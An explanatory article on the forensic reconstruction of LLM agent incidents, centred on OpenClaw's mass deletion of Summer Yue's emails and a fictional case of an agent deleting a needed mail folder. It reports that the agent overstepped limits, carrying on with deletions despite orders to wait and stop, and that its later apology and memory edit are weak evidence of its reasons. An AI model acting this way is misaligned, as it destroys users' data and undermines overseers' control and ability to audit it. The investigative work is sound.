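# Limits of reconstructing an LLM agent's behaviour after an incident

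## How an LLM agent acts and what its files record

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) that software runs in a loop. The model writes a request to use a tool, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model continues from there. People now give such agents access to their mail, files and customers' accounts. When an agent does damage, someone has to work out what it did, what information the model had at the time and why it acted, and much of the evidence is whatever the software happened to save.

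In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence safety lab, asked the open-source assistant OpenClaw to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to, but it deleted hundreds of emails. Screenshots that Willison (2026) reproduced show it running one deletion command after another while Yue typed orders to stop.

Yue attributed the deletions to compaction, a step in which the software replaces the earlier parts of a long exchange with a shorter summary so that the run can continue. She said her real inbox was far bigger than her test inbox and triggered compaction, and her instruction was lost. Another user suspected that the agent had standing notes with instructions to be proactive. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue answered that she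 had deleted every such note she could find but might have missed one, and that she had not figured that part out yet. Both explanations fit the deletions, and both could be true. The text the model received just before the first deletion would help to choose between them. Whether that text still exists depends on how an agent works.

### One turn, followed through a refund

A language model keeps nothing between calls. The caller must resend the whole message history with every request, as Slack's *Managing context in long-run agentic applications* explains. For an agent, software called the harness does this. It combines standing instructions, descriptions of available tools, earlier messages, tool results and often memory files, which are stored notes that the agent or the user can change. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens (words or parts of words), and that exact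 sequence is the context.

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why agents behave differently from run to run, follow a customer-support agent through a refund dispute. Before round $r$ of the loop the agent has a state

$$S_r = (G, C_r, M_r, \mathsf{Tools}_r, E_r).$$

Here $G$ is the customer's goal of settling the dispute, $C_r$ is the conversation so far, and $M_r$ is the refund policy and account history that the harness has retrieved. $\mathsf{Tools}_r$ contains the tools for looking up orders, paying refunds, issuing credits and escalating to a human. $E_r$ is the outside world, which includes the order database, the clock and the support queue. The state contains much more than the context does, since a database may hold a million orders but the model receives only the rows that a tool call has fetched.

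From the context the model computes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The temperature $T$ is a setting that evens out the probabilities when it is high and concentrates them on the most likely continuation when it is low. Hydari and Iqbal use an example vocabulary of four possible continuations. With $T = 1$, their scores give the probabilities below, and the last column comes from laying those probabilities end to end between 0 and 1.

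| Continuation | Score | Probability | Random draws that select it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `lookup_order` | 2.5 | 0.637 | 0 to 0.637 |
| `escalate_case` | 1.35 | 0.202 | 0.637 to 0.839 |
| `ask_clarify` | 1.0 | 0.142 | 0.839 to 0.981 |
| `deny_request` | −1.0 | 0.019 | 0.981 to 1 |

Next comes sampling. A pseudo-random number generator produces a number between 0 and 1, and the decoder, the routine that picks tokens, takes the continuation whose interval contains it. A draw of 0.40 looks up the order; a draw of 0.70 escalates the case. (A real model splits these names into several tokens, so two runs part at the first fragment that differs.) The chosen token joins the context, the model scores the next one, and so on until the output is complete:

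`{"tool": "lookup_order", "arguments": {"order_id": "A173"}}`

The harness parses this text into an action, runs the lookup, appends the result and calls the model again. If the draw had been 0.70, the model would have output a call to `escalate_case` with the reason "refund dispute", and a human would have received the case before the agent had looked at the order. Every later call in that run would then start from a different context, so the two runs' trajectories (the full sequences of outputs, actions and observations) can differ greatly.

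Commercial agents run the same loop but put much more into the context. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent adds a message about file permissions, any standing instructions from the developer and user, and the working directory before the user's request. The harness does not write the final prompt, because OpenAI's server supplies the system message and sets the order of the opening items.

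The files on disk can also differ from what the model received. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the harness rebuilds the system prompt for each run from workspace files, and by default it cuts each file off at 12,000 characters. It also drops old tool results from the prompt to save space, but keeps them in the transcript, the stored log of messages, tool calls and results. An investigator who finds a safety rule at the bottom of a long file, or a warning in an old tool result, can't assume that it was in the prompt when the model acted.

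### A random draw and a fixed function

Hydari and Iqbal describe the output $Y_r$ of a model call in two ways. Written with $c_r$ for the context (they write the whole state and leave the step from state to context implicit), the everyday description is

$$Y_r \sim D_\lambda\big(P_\theta(\cdot \mid c_r)\big).$$

$P_\theta$ stands for the probabilities that a model with weights $\theta$ computes, and $D_\lambda$ for the decoder with its settings $\lambda$, such as temperature. The output is a draw from a distribution. But a pseudo-random number generator is an ordinary deterministic algorithm, and the same internal state $R_r$ always yields the same numbers. Fix that state, along with the weights, the context, the decoder and the numerical environment in which the arithmetic runs, and nothing random remains:

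$$Y_r = D_\lambda\big(P_\theta(\cdot \mid c_r), R_r\big).$$

So anyone who has all five ingredients can, in principle, repeat an agent's behaviour. But a typical installation that calls a provider's model over the internet stores very few of them.

The provider keeps the model's weights. Local files record the model's name and version, which Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, found in the configuration and session files on the disk of an OpenClaw installation. The user controls only some of the decoder's settings. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, Anthropic's Claude 5 Sonnet ignores any temperature or related sampling value that a caller sends, so a value in the caller's logs would not show what the run used. The random state is not in Gruber and Hilgert's inventory or among the events that OpenClaw's documentation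 lists as captured. The numerical environment, which includes how the provider's server grouped requests at that moment, also leaves no local trace.

Some agents have begun to store the context. Gruber and Hilgert found that the version of OpenClaw they studied, from February 2026, did not. According to OpenClaw's *Trajectory bundles*, current versions record the compiled context and the submitted prompt by default, though only within size and age limits, and a user can turn this off. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has made a similar change. Apache SkyWalking's *Claude Code Adapter* reports that one machine's history contained 736 snapshots of the system prompt, spread over 42 of 44 sessions, all from version 2.1.259 or later. The 56,505 records from earlier versions contained none.

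Better recording helps only while the files are kept. In another count for the same document, 330 of the 345 sessions listed in Claude Code's prompt history had no surviving transcript because the program deletes old ones. Later analysis cannot fill such gaps. The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) concludes that structuring or mining logs afterwards cannot faithfully recover evidence that the system omitted during the run.

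### Where variation enters

The sampler is one of several sources of differences between runs, though it gets most of the attention. Hydari and Iqbal sort these sources by layer, and the table applies their typology to the refund agent.

| Layer | What varies | In the refund case | What a replay would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding | The token drawn | Lookup or escalation from an identical context | Same model, context, decoder and random state |
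| Model computation and serving | The probabilities, slightly | 0.637 comes out as a nearby number | Control over the servers |
| State and context construction | The text the model receives | An older refund policy, or a missing tool | The saved context, memory and tool list |
| Parsing and orchestration | How the harness handles the output | A malformed call leads to a retry or a fallback | Same parser, validation rules and timing |
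| Tools and environment | What an action returns | The order's status has changed | Recorded tool results |
| Workflow | The accumulated outcome | Refund paid, refused or left with a human | No single control; someone has to trace the process |

The bottom row is a consequence of the others and adds no randomness of its own. A random seed, the number that sets the generator's starting state, controls only the top row, so fixing it does not stop a database from changing. The row on context construction is the most likely to mislead an investigator, because the model can receive two different contexts when a customer sends the same message twice. Someone who types the original request into the agent a week later and sees it behave perfectly has not tested it under the same conditions as the incident.

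### What the agent did, what the model had, and why it acted

After the OpenClaw incident, Kate Crawford, a research professor at the University of Southern California, called for an audit of the whole "agent train" to reveal what went wrong and who is responsible (Ahmed, 2026, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*). Such an audit has to establish what the agent did, what the model had in its context, and why the agent acted. Stored files are good evidence of what the agent did but much weaker evidence of the other two.

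The transcript is often enough to establish what an agent did. It pairs each tool call and its arguments with the result, and an investigator can arrange these pairs in a timeline. Gruber and Hilgert treat this timeline as a factual record, which an examiner compiles "without yet attempting to explain why".

The context is harder to reconstruct, and Yue's messages show how a record can mislead. The screenshots show her writing "Do not do that" at 6:01 pm, followed by more commands from the agent, but they don't show whether the model had received her message. Gruber and Hilgert describe a state in OpenClaw sessions in which incoming messages wait in a queue. If Yue's message was still in the queue, the harness failed to deliver it, and the remedy is an emergency stop that bypasses the queue. If it was already in the context, the model carried on despite it, which is a far more worrying fault.

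Explaining why the agent acted is harder still, because very different causes can leave identical files. Suppose the refund agent escalated a case it should have looked up, and the only surviving record is the `escalate_case` call with its result. Perhaps the context was ordinary and the draw landed between 0.637 and 0.839. Or perhaps the context contained an old memory note about sending refund disputes to a human, which raised the probability of escalation to 0.90, and someone has since deleted the note. The same line is written to disk in both cases. In the notation above, with everything else held fixed, the files are a function of the pair $(c_r, R_r)$, and many pairs give the same value, so an investigator cannot tell from the files alone which pair produced them.

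Given the files, an investigator who began by thinking the two contexts equally likely should now favour the memory note by 0.90 to 0.202, or about 4.5 to 1, which is a probability of roughly 82%. This is useful evidence, but the result depends on the even starting odds, which had no particular basis. A backup copy of the memory file would be much stronger evidence.

Asking the agent does not establish why it acted. According to Windows Central, OpenClaw apologised to Yue after the deletions, agreed that it had violated her instruction and reported that it had written a rule about explicit approval into its memory. The apology was new output generated from a later context that included her complaint, so it is weak evidence about the cause of the earlier commands. If the agent did save the rule, it also altered the memory that an investigator would want to see in its original state.

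If the context and the random state were both saved and the provider were willing to rerun the call, the replay would produce the escalation again. It would still not show which part of the context mattered. The refund policy, the account history, the memory note and the customer's angry tone would all be candidates. Gruber and Hilgert similarly conclude from the model's randomness that even a complete reconstruction of the inputs does not guarantee a unique explanation. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* points out that richer traces may still lack the evidence needed to answer a particular question.

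For an investigator, an explanation is a claim about which inputs or dispositions made the action likely. An example is "The memory note raised the chance of escalation from 20% to 90%", which someone could test by running the agent many times with and without the note. This kind of explanation leaves out nearly all of the computation inside the network. Describing that computation in full would be a different and much larger task, and an operator can decide whether to remove the note without it.

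Even so, some actions can be explained only by the model's probabilities and a random draw. In the toy example, the model gives `deny_request` a probability of 0.019, so it would refuse about 190 of 10,000 identical requests. A customer who was refused could learn that the model refuses about one such request in fifty and that random sampling happened to select a refusal in their case. The refusal need not come from a hidden instruction, and the fault an operator could correct is the refusal rate.

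## OpenClaw: which traces stay on disk and which are never stored

Gruber and Hilgert, digital forensics researchers in Germany, studied which files each kind of activity by OpenClaw leaves on a real machine, and how far an examiner could reconstruct events from them. OpenClaw is the assistant that deleted Summer Yue's emails. To their knowledge, theirs was the first published forensic analysis of a personal AI assistant.

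OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer or server. Its central process, the gateway, runs continuously, receives messages from apps such as Telegram and WhatsApp, and executes the tools the model requests. The model itself usually runs on a provider's servers. A copy of the disk therefore contains what OpenClaw saved, but not the computation behind the model's replies.

### A disk image after every action

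The researchers installed OpenClaw version 2026.2.2-3 on a Debian 13 Linux virtual machine. People often run OpenClaw on rented Linux servers, and the recommended Windows installation also uses a Linux layer. Before generating any data, the researchers read OpenClaw's source code to learn where it might store information.

The researchers then installed the agent, set it up, sent it text and voice messages, added calendar events and had it start subagents, which are temporary helpers that take on part of a task. After each action, they copied the whole virtual disk. If $q_i$ is the state of the disk before action $\sigma_i$ and $q_{i+1}$ the state after it, the difference $\delta_i$ between the two copies contains every file that appeared, disappeared, or changed its name, content or timestamps.

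Linux also writes files in the background, so the researchers filtered out changes unrelated to the action. They opened the remaining files and compared the contents with the messages they had sent. An investigator in a real case has no list of known inputs to compare against, so a catalogue made in a laboratory is useful. Once researchers have established where and in what format OpenClaw writes tool calls, an examiner can go straight to them on a seized machine.

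### What an examiner recovers

Almost all the traces were in one hidden folder, `.openclaw`, in the user's home directory. The most informative files were the session transcripts, where a unique identifier links each tool call to its result. The result also includes the time and an error flag and, for a shell command, may include how long the command ran and its exit code. After a deletion like Yue's, an examiner could read the exact command and check the result to see whether it had succeeded.

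A separate runtime log records the start and end of each tool call under the same identifier, but the program deletes this log after a day. A call that appears in the log but not in the transcript suggests that someone has edited the transcript.

The folder also contained the configuration, the memory files, any files the user had uploaded, and the scheduled jobs with a history of their runs. If no user message immediately precedes an action, it may come from a job that the user set up weeks earlier, and the run history links the action to that job.

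When the main agent starts a subagent, the subagent's transcript lists the instructions under the role "user", as if a person had typed them. To find their source, an examiner has to follow the session identifiers back to the main agent's tool call. With some providers, the transcript also contains more than the user saw, because the harness sends only the final text to the chat and leaves out the tool calls and reasoning. A command in the transcript therefore doesn't prove that the user knew about it.

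Gruber and Hilgert sort all this evidence into five classes:

- **Reasoning and cognition:** the text a model writes before it acts, to the extent that the provider returns it (often only a summary).
- **Identity and configuration:** the model, tools, permissions and standing instructions.
- **Knowledge and recall:** memory files, the profile of the user and the index for searching them.
- **Communication:** messages, attachments and the channels that carried them.
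- **Actions and effects:** tool calls, their results and scheduled jobs.

One transcript can supply evidence for several classes. An examiner combines the classes to trace an action back to a user's message, a memory entry or a schedule, and then judges how independently the agent acted. The researchers suggest four verdicts: the user ordered the action directly, the agent derived it from an ambiguous instruction, the agent initiated it, or nobody can tell.

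### The context, part by part

The transcript preserves the conversation, but the model receives much more. In an example on the *Context* page of OpenClaw's documentation, the system prompt is 38,412 characters long and the machine-readable tool descriptions add another 31,988. The version that Gruber and Hilgert examined kept no complete copy of either. The table shows what an examiner would find for each part of the context in that version.

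| Part of the context | What is on the disk | Status |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Most of the ingredients, and sometimes a report of their sizes | Assembled text lost |
| Injected workspace files | The files as they are now, and some earlier text in the transcript | Partly stored |
| Tool descriptions | Tool names, and sometimes the lengths of the descriptions | Text as sent lost |
| List of skills | Sometimes a snapshot with the wording sent to the model | Stored if the snapshot exists |
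| Retrieved memory | The memory files, the search index and whatever the agent read through a tool | Partly stored |
| Compacted history | The summary and its place in the transcript | Stored |
| Text added by the provider | Nothing | Lost |

According to OpenClaw, the harness builds the system prompt for each run from the workspace files, the lists of tools and skills, the time, and details of the machine and the model. Because the program is open source, an examiner who knows which version ran can read the code that builds the prompt and could run it again. The result would match the original prompt only if every input were the same as in the original run.

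**Workspace files** contain the agent's standing rules. `SOUL.md` sets out its personality and safety boundaries, `USER.md` collects facts about the user, and `AGENTS.md` gives general instructions. The disk holds their current text. Some earlier text survives in the transcript, because the harness records the content whenever the agent reads or edits a file through a tool. Changes the user makes in a text editor leave no such record.

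The model relies on a tool's description to work out what the tool does and when to call it. If an agent deletes emails that it should have archived, an investigator will want to know how the two tools were described to it, but the stored tool names do not show this. For built-in tools, the source code of the same version can provide some of the missing information. The runtime log also lists the tools available to the model, but it does not name the session, so the investigator has to match each list to a run by its time.

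A skill is a file of instructions for a particular kind of task. The harness lists only each skill's name, location and short description in the prompt, and the model is supposed to open the full file when it needs it. The session index may contain the exact wording of this list, the only part of the system prompt that an examiner might recover word for word. If the model opened a skill file, the transcript should contain the call that opened it.

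**Retrieved memory.** The harness inserts `MEMORY.md`, a file of selected long-term notes, into the system prompt, so its earlier text is as hard to recover as that of any other workspace file. Daily notes are easier to trace. Under the instructions in `AGENTS.md`, the model should read the two most recent ones when a session starts, and it does so through tool calls whose results are saved in the transcript. If the transcript contains no such call, the model probably acted without those notes. OpenClaw can also build an index for finding passages by similarity of meaning. An examiner can use the index to find what a search could have returned, but needs a record of the search itself to know what it did return.

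**Compacted history** survives best. The harness writes each summary into the transcript at the point where it replaced the earlier messages in the context. OpenClaw's *Session state on disk* describes the current transcript as append-only, so compaction adds a summary without erasing the original messages. With such a transcript, an investigator could test Yue's explanation that compaction removed her order to wait. If the order is missing from both the summary and the messages that the harness kept after it, the conversation sent to the model no longer contained it. If the order is in either, compaction did not remove it, and the investigator has to look for another cause.

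According to OpenClaw's documentation, the context includes hidden wrappers and headers that the provider adds and the user cannot see. An examiner cannot recover this text from the user's disk. The transcript does record how many tokens each call used, so the examiner can roughly check a reconstructed context by comparing its token count with the recorded one. A large discrepancy means that the reconstruction is missing text or includes text that does not belong. A match is weaker evidence, since different wordings can have the same number of tokens.

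### The prompt report: names and lengths

OpenClaw can also keep a summary of the prompt in its session index, as `systemPromptReport`. The summary lists each tool's name and description length, and each workspace file's name, path and number of characters injected. It does not include the full tool descriptions that the harness sent.

A recorded file length can still reveal a later edit, though a matching length doesn't rule one out. If the report lists `USER.md` at 388 characters and the file on disk now has 450, the file has changed since the run. If both figures are 388, it may still have changed. For example, a user who edits "delete nothing before 6 pm" to "delete nothing before 9 pm" withdraws the agent's permission to delete at 7 pm without changing the file's length.

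Gruber and Hilgert also found the report unreliable. It may be missing, and where it exists it may describe only the latest state of the session. The second problem matters after an incident because people tend to keep talking to the agent. Yue complained to hers, and it answered. If that exchange replaced the report, an examiner would find the measurements of a prompt that the harness assembled after the damage. Users can inspect the current prompt with the `/context` command, but it reports sizes and the largest contributors without printing the full text.

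### What later versions store

Later versions of OpenClaw record the context by default, which closes much of this gap. Their exports can include the system prompt and the tool definitions.

OpenClaw limits how much of a session it records, and its developers have changed which part of a long session survives. According to the documentation from June 2026, recording stopped once a session had produced 10 MiB of data, so the recording of a long session lacked the end, where the incident was likely to be. The current documentation describes a rolling window of the same size, from which OpenClaw drops the oldest events to make room for new ones. The user's first instruction should still be in the transcript, but the full context that surrounded it may be lost.

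The program also removes complete runs after 14 days, and removes more if the total exceeds 512 MiB. If a customer complains three weeks after an agent mishandled their account, the transcript may still show every tool call, but the captured context will be gone. The program replaces very long strings with a marker, and a crash can destroy events not yet written to the database.

An investigator would do well to copy the database quickly rather than rely on the built-in export command, which redacts credentials, images and some file paths. The export's separate system-prompt file contains the latest prompt the program captured, which may postdate the incident if the agent has kept running. The prompt used in the relevant run has to come from the timeline of events, if it survives there.

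The new storage also made part of the original catalogue out of date within months. Gruber and Hilgert had warned that OpenClaw was changing quickly. In February, OpenClaw stored each session's transcript in its own text file and indexed the files in `sessions.json`. It now keeps both the transcripts and the index in a database for each agent and treats the old files as data to migrate. The current exporter does not read context recordings made before July 2026. On a machine that has been in use all year, an examiner may need to search the database for recent events and the old files for earlier ones.

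### One reminder, two sets of traces

When Gruber and Hilgert repeated the same request for a reminder, OpenClaw created a scheduled job in some runs, and in others it edited `HEARTBEAT.md`, a standing list of tasks that the agent checks periodically.

A scheduled job and an edit to `HEARTBEAT.md` could both get the user a reminder, but they leave different evidence. The job has its own definition, with a time or an interval, and the harness adds an entry to a history file whenever the job runs. The edit leaves a line of text, a new modification time on the file and a tool call in the transcript, but no separate run history. An examiner who looks only in the folder for scheduled jobs would miss a reminder set through `HEARTBEAT.md` and might conclude that nobody had asked for one.

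Examiners routinely infer from a missing file that ordinary software did not perform an action, but this inference is weaker for an agent. If a program creates a certain file every time someone exports a document, the file's absence is good evidence that no export took place. Comparing disk images is a good way to find such regularities. With an agent, however, one pair of images shows only what a request did on that occasion, and the same request may do something else next time.

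Configuration files, credential stores, the folder layout and the patterns in which files appeared stayed the same across the runs. The reasoning traces, the sequences of tool choices and the memory entries that the agent wrote varied. Variation in memory entries can also affect what the model does later, because the harness or the agent may load an entry into a later context.

The researchers name three sources of variation: random sampling, small differences in the assembled context, and changing responses from outside services. They fixed every variable they could control and still could not make OpenClaw behave identically. They say the reminder's outcome depended on the context the model received, but they do not report how often each outcome occurred. The runs therefore show that one request can produce different traces, but not how much of the difference came from sampling. To separate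 the causes, they would have had to confirm that two runs started from exactly the same context, and the version they studied did not save that context.

### How far the findings reach

Gruber and Hilgert identify three limits on any reconstruction. First, an examiner can see only part of the model's reasoning. Second, the context is not stored on disk, and the memory and configuration behind it may have changed before the examination. Third, the model's behaviour is partly random. Later versions of OpenClaw ease the second limit by saving the context for a while, but the other two remain.

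The study examined one assistant on one operating system, concentrating on its core functions and leaving out companion devices such as phones. It did not test how long the evidence lasts. It covered only files on disk, not the computer's main memory or network traffic.

An investigator can look in memory and network traffic for a context that never reached the disk, since the harness has to hold the text in memory and then send it to the provider. Walker, Gharaibeh and colleagues had already tried both in *Forensic Analysis of Artifacts from Microsoft's Multi-Agent LLM Platform AutoGen* (2024). AutoGen is a framework for building teams of agents that work by sending each other messages. On a Windows 10 virtual machine, the researchers gave a pair of agents three small tasks, including writing a program that counts prime numbers. They stopped each run after three messages and immediately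 copied the machine's disk and memory.

The disk showed that AutoGen had been installed and when, and the script that started the agents contained the user's opening request. Fragments of the model's responses sometimes turned up in memory, but not consistently across tasks. The network recording showed connections to OpenAI's servers, but encryption hid the content, and the researchers did not try to break it. These conditions were favourable, because few investigators will be able to copy a computer's memory moments after an agent has finished. By the time a user notices the damage, other programs may have overwritten the fragments.

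AutoGen once had a logging function that could have preserved the exchange, but its developers had deprecated it by version 0.2. Without those logs, Walker and colleagues could not determine whether the surviving traces distinguish a person's prompts from an agent's. An examiner can tell them apart in OpenClaw's transcripts, provided they follow the links between sessions.

Gruber and Hilgert compare both agents with the ChatGPT mobile app, which Dragonas, Lambrinoudakis and Nakoutis had examined in 2024. The phones held chat messages, uploaded files, voice recordings, the user's custom instructions and the model version. They held no reasoning traces and almost no record of actions and effects. The app ran no tools on the phone, so it had few local actions to record. AutoGen's agents did carry out tasks, but an examiner would still have found no structured record of their actions.

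Gruber and Hilgert point out that Walker and colleagues examined AutoGen using the traditional categories of disk, memory and network evidence, and did not look specifically for reasoning traces or structured records of actions. Where a class of evidence is empty for AutoGen, the software may have saved nothing, or nobody may have checked.

All the AI-related evidence from the two earlier studies fitted into the five classes, and Gruber and Hilgert take this as preliminary support for their scheme. The support is modest, because classes as broad as "knowledge" and "communication" could hold almost any file. The scheme is more convincing as a checklist, since an examiner who goes through it has to look for a record of the agent's actions before reporting that none exists.

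## A worked example: rebuilding a context after memory and settings have changed

An examiner usually reaches a machine days after the incident. By then, the agent, its user and the software have all made further changes to the machine's files. The following example is fictional, but its files behave as described in OpenClaw's documentation and source code, or as seen in Gruber and Hilgert's tests.

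A user runs OpenClaw on a home server and has not updated it since February 2026. At 15:20 on a Monday in November, the user writes to it in a private chat: "Please clear up my old project folders." The agent runs a command that deletes a mail folder called Harbour, which held two years of correspondence the user still needed. An examiner copies the disk on Thursday.

The transcript contains the request, the command and a result showing that the command succeeded, so nobody disputes what the agent did. The provider returned no reasoning text with the call. To explain why the agent deleted Harbour, the examiner has to work out what else the model had in its context at 15:20. The files have changed a lot since then.

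| When | Event | Trace on Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| Friday | The agent adds a note to `MEMORY.md`: Harbour is a copy of the archive and can go | Tool call in the transcript |
| Weekend | The user tidies `MEMORY.md` in a text editor | None |
| Monday, 11:10 | The agent opens a contractor's handover page | Page text in the transcript |
| Monday, 11:30 | Compaction | Entry in the transcript |
| Monday, 14:50 | A subagent lists folders with no recent mail | Renamed transcript |
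| Monday, 15:20 | The agent deletes Harbour | Tool call and result |
| Tuesday | The agent rewrites `MEMORY.md` | Tool call with the new text |
| Tuesday | The user edits `AGENTS.md` and `openclaw.json` by hand | A modification time on `AGENTS.md` |
| Wednesday | The user updates OpenClaw | New settings file and a backup |

### Memory and standing instructions

According to OpenClaw's *Memory* page, which covers earlier versions, the harness inserts `MEMORY.md` only in the user's main private session, not in group chats. Monday's request came through the private chat, so the model should have received the file. The examiner needs the file's text as of Monday afternoon.

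The transcript records the agent's own edits to the file. Friday's edit includes the note about Harbour, and on Tuesday the agent replaced the whole file with a version that lacks it. If nobody else changed the file, the note was still there on Monday. But the user also tidied the file at the weekend and cannot remember which lines they deleted. Tuesday's call does not show whether the note survived the weekend, because a logged write contains only the new text, not the text it replaced.

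The search index is no help either, because OpenClaw refreshes it when a file changes, and by Thursday it matches the new text.

Agents also write to memory when nobody has asked them to. Shortly before compaction, OpenClaw runs a silent turn in which it reminds the model to save anything important, and the user normally sees no reply. The *Memory* page gives the point at which this happens as the size of the model's context window minus two reserves. With the default reserves and a window of 200,000 tokens, that is

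$$200{,}000 - 20{,}000 - 4{,}000 = 176{,}000 \text{ tokens}.$$

Such a turn would have run on Monday before the 11:30 compaction, and may have written to memory even if, as the user said, they "didn't touch the memory that day". OpenClaw's *Session management deep dive* lists a field for the time of the last such write, but each later write replaces that time.

`AGENTS.md`, the file of general instructions, presents a similar problem. The agent last read it through a tool in October, when it contained the rule "When a project is finished, delete its mail folder." On Thursday the rule is missing. The user says they removed it weeks ago, but they have an interest in the date, because it determines whether the agent was following their orders.

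File timestamps help with some files. `SOUL.md` was last modified in March, so its text was the same on Monday as on Thursday, unless someone has reset the timestamp. `AGENTS.md` was last modified on Tuesday at 08:40. The transcript contains no tool call at that time, which suggests that the edit was made outside the agent's tools. The timestamp doesn't show what changed. The edit could have changed the rule, or it could have fixed a spelling mistake elsewhere in the file, weeks after the rule had been removed. A file system normally keeps only the latest modification time, so each edit overwrites the date of the previous one.

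Current versions of OpenClaw would also record the agent's latest tracked write to `MEMORY.md` and `USER.md`. The record, described in OpenClaw's *Memory provenance and deletion*, contains the time and session of the write and a hash, a short fingerprint of the file's text. Edits from a text editor or a shell command do not update the record, so a file that no longer matches its hash has changed since that write. The hash cannot restore the old text, and the record covers only the latest tracked write.

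### A backup with the wrong date

OpenClaw's main settings file, `openclaw.json`, specifies the model, the tools and the permissions. Whenever OpenClaw changes this file, it first backs up the existing version, and it records the time of the change in the new file's `lastTouchedAt` field. Gruber and Hilgert suggest approximating the settings in force at a given time by using the most recent backup whose `lastTouchedAt` value precedes that time.

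The rule works as long as OpenClaw makes all the changes. According to OpenClaw's source code, the copying and stamping happen only when the program itself writes the file. The user's edit on Tuesday therefore created no backup and left the old stamp in place. In the example it goes wrong as follows:

1. On the Sunday before the incident, OpenClaw writes the settings and stamps them "Sunday". These are the settings in force on Monday.
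2. On Tuesday the user, annoyed that the agent keeps forgetting things, opens the file in a text editor and changes how quickly OpenClaw drops old tool results from the prompt. The stamp still reads "Sunday".
3. On Wednesday the updated program converts some outdated settings at startup. It copies the existing file to `openclaw.json.bak` and writes a new one.
4. On Thursday the examiner looks for the latest backup stamped before Monday afternoon and finds `openclaw.json.bak`, stamped "Sunday". It contains Tuesday's settings.

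The folder no longer contains the file that was in force on Monday. The backup's modification time does not show that the backup differs from that file, because it records when OpenClaw made the copy on Wednesday. According to OpenClaw's configuration guide, the gateway applies most hand edits without a restart, so the examiner cannot rely on a restart to date the change.

OpenClaw also keeps only five backups of its settings, and each write pushes out the oldest. A copy of Monday's settings would survive five later writes and disappear at the sixth, which could happen in one afternoon if the user reconfigures the agent after a scare. An extra copy saved as evidence can also be lost, because later OpenClaw code deletes any file whose name begins with `openclaw.json.bak.` and does not belong to its numbered series. If someone saves Monday's settings as `openclaw.json.bak.incident` in the same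 folder, the program will delete that file the next time it writes its settings.

### The update

Wednesday's update changed the program that builds the context. An examiner who regenerates Monday's prompt with the updated version will get a prompt built under different rules.

Some of the differences affect the memory files. According to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, when the user starts a new session with a command, the harness now loads today's and yesterday's notes rather than leaving the model to read them. It also leaves `MEMORY.md` and `USER.md` out of the prompt if its records mark them as untrusted, for example because the agent wrote to them after reading material from the internet. The default limit on the length of an injected file has varied between 12,000 and 20,000 characters, so one version's prompt could lack a rule that another's includes.

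The update can also trigger further changes to the evidence. "Dreaming" is a scheduled background process that picks out material worth keeping, adds it to `MEMORY.md` and can merge or replace older entries. In July 2026, OpenClaw's *Memory overview* described it as off by default, but the current page describes it as on by default. A user who updates after an incident and changes nothing else may therefore cause Dreaming to rewrite the memory file the examiner most wants to see. OpenClaw keeps copies of some text from before these rewrites, but in the example the earliest copy would date from Wednesday, after the agent had already replaced the file.

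To rebuild the prompt properly, the examiner has to find out which version ran on Monday and use its code. The settings backups record a time and the version that last wrote the settings, but a different version may have been running later. Here Sunday's version number and the user's account both indicate the February version. The examiner also has to look for Monday's transcript among the old session files, because the current program imports them only when someone runs the repair command `openclaw doctor --fix`. According to OpenClaw's *Config basics*, that command can also replace the settings with an earlier copy, so someone should copy the disk before the owner runs it.

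### Records with an expiry date

Other evidence disappears on a timer, though the nominal period is only a rough guide to what is left.

| Record | When it goes | On Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| Entry in the list of subagent runs | 60 minutes after creation, by default | Gone |
| Runtime log | At the first clean-up once it is 24 hours old | Gone since Wednesday |
| Separate session for a scheduled job | After 24 hours, by default | None in this case |
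| Settings backup | At the sixth later write | Present, but misleading |
| Entry for an inactive session | After 30 days, by default | Present |

Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw deletes old runtime logs when its logger starts or when someone changes the logger's settings. Wednesday's update restarted the gateway, which triggered the deletion of Monday's log. The log might still have been on the disk if the gateway had run without interruption from Monday to Thursday. It listed the tools available to the model at 15:20, so without it the examiner can no longer check whether they included one for archiving mail.

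More evidence survives from the subagent. Its entry disappeared from the list of runs on Monday afternoon, but OpenClaw's *Sub-agents* explains that automatic archiving only renames the transcript, adding `.deleted` and a timestamp to the filename. The examiner reads the renamed file and finds that the subagent only listed folders, including Harbour, and deleted nothing.

According to the same page, subagents receive `AGENTS.md` and `TOOLS.md` but not the other workspace files. If the rule about finished projects was still in `AGENTS.md` on Monday, the subagent had it too and might have mentioned it in its report. The report doesn't mention the rule, but this is only slight evidence that the rule was gone, because the main agent had asked only for a list.

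### The conversation and the handover page

The compaction entry shows most of what the model had in its context from the day's conversation. It contains a summary of the morning and a pointer, `firstKeptEntryId`, to the first message that OpenClaw kept in full, which is from 11:05. The summary, which covers the conversation before then, does not mention Harbour, so the model had no instruction from that part of the conversation to delete it.

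At 11:10 on Monday the agent opened the contractor's handover page, which included the sentence "Delete the Harbour folder once the handover is complete". The contractor had written it for a colleague. By Thursday the contractor had revised the page and the sentence was gone, so an examiner who visited the page would find nothing suspicious. The transcript still contains the text as the tool returned it on Monday, and the examiner should rely on that copy. The same applies to results returned by databases and mail servers. A new request for the list of folders would not show Harbour, because the agent has deleted it.

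A stored result contains only what the tool returned. In earlier versions, a memory search returned passages of at most about 700 characters, so an examiner who finds a warning elsewhere in the same file cannot assume that the search returned it.

The examiner has the full text of the handover page but does not know whether it was still in the model's prompt at 15:20. Compaction had kept the page, but OpenClaw may have pruned the old tool result from the prompt afterwards, and the transcript looks the same either way. Monday's pruning settings would help, but the user changed them by hand on Tuesday.

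### Changes at the provider

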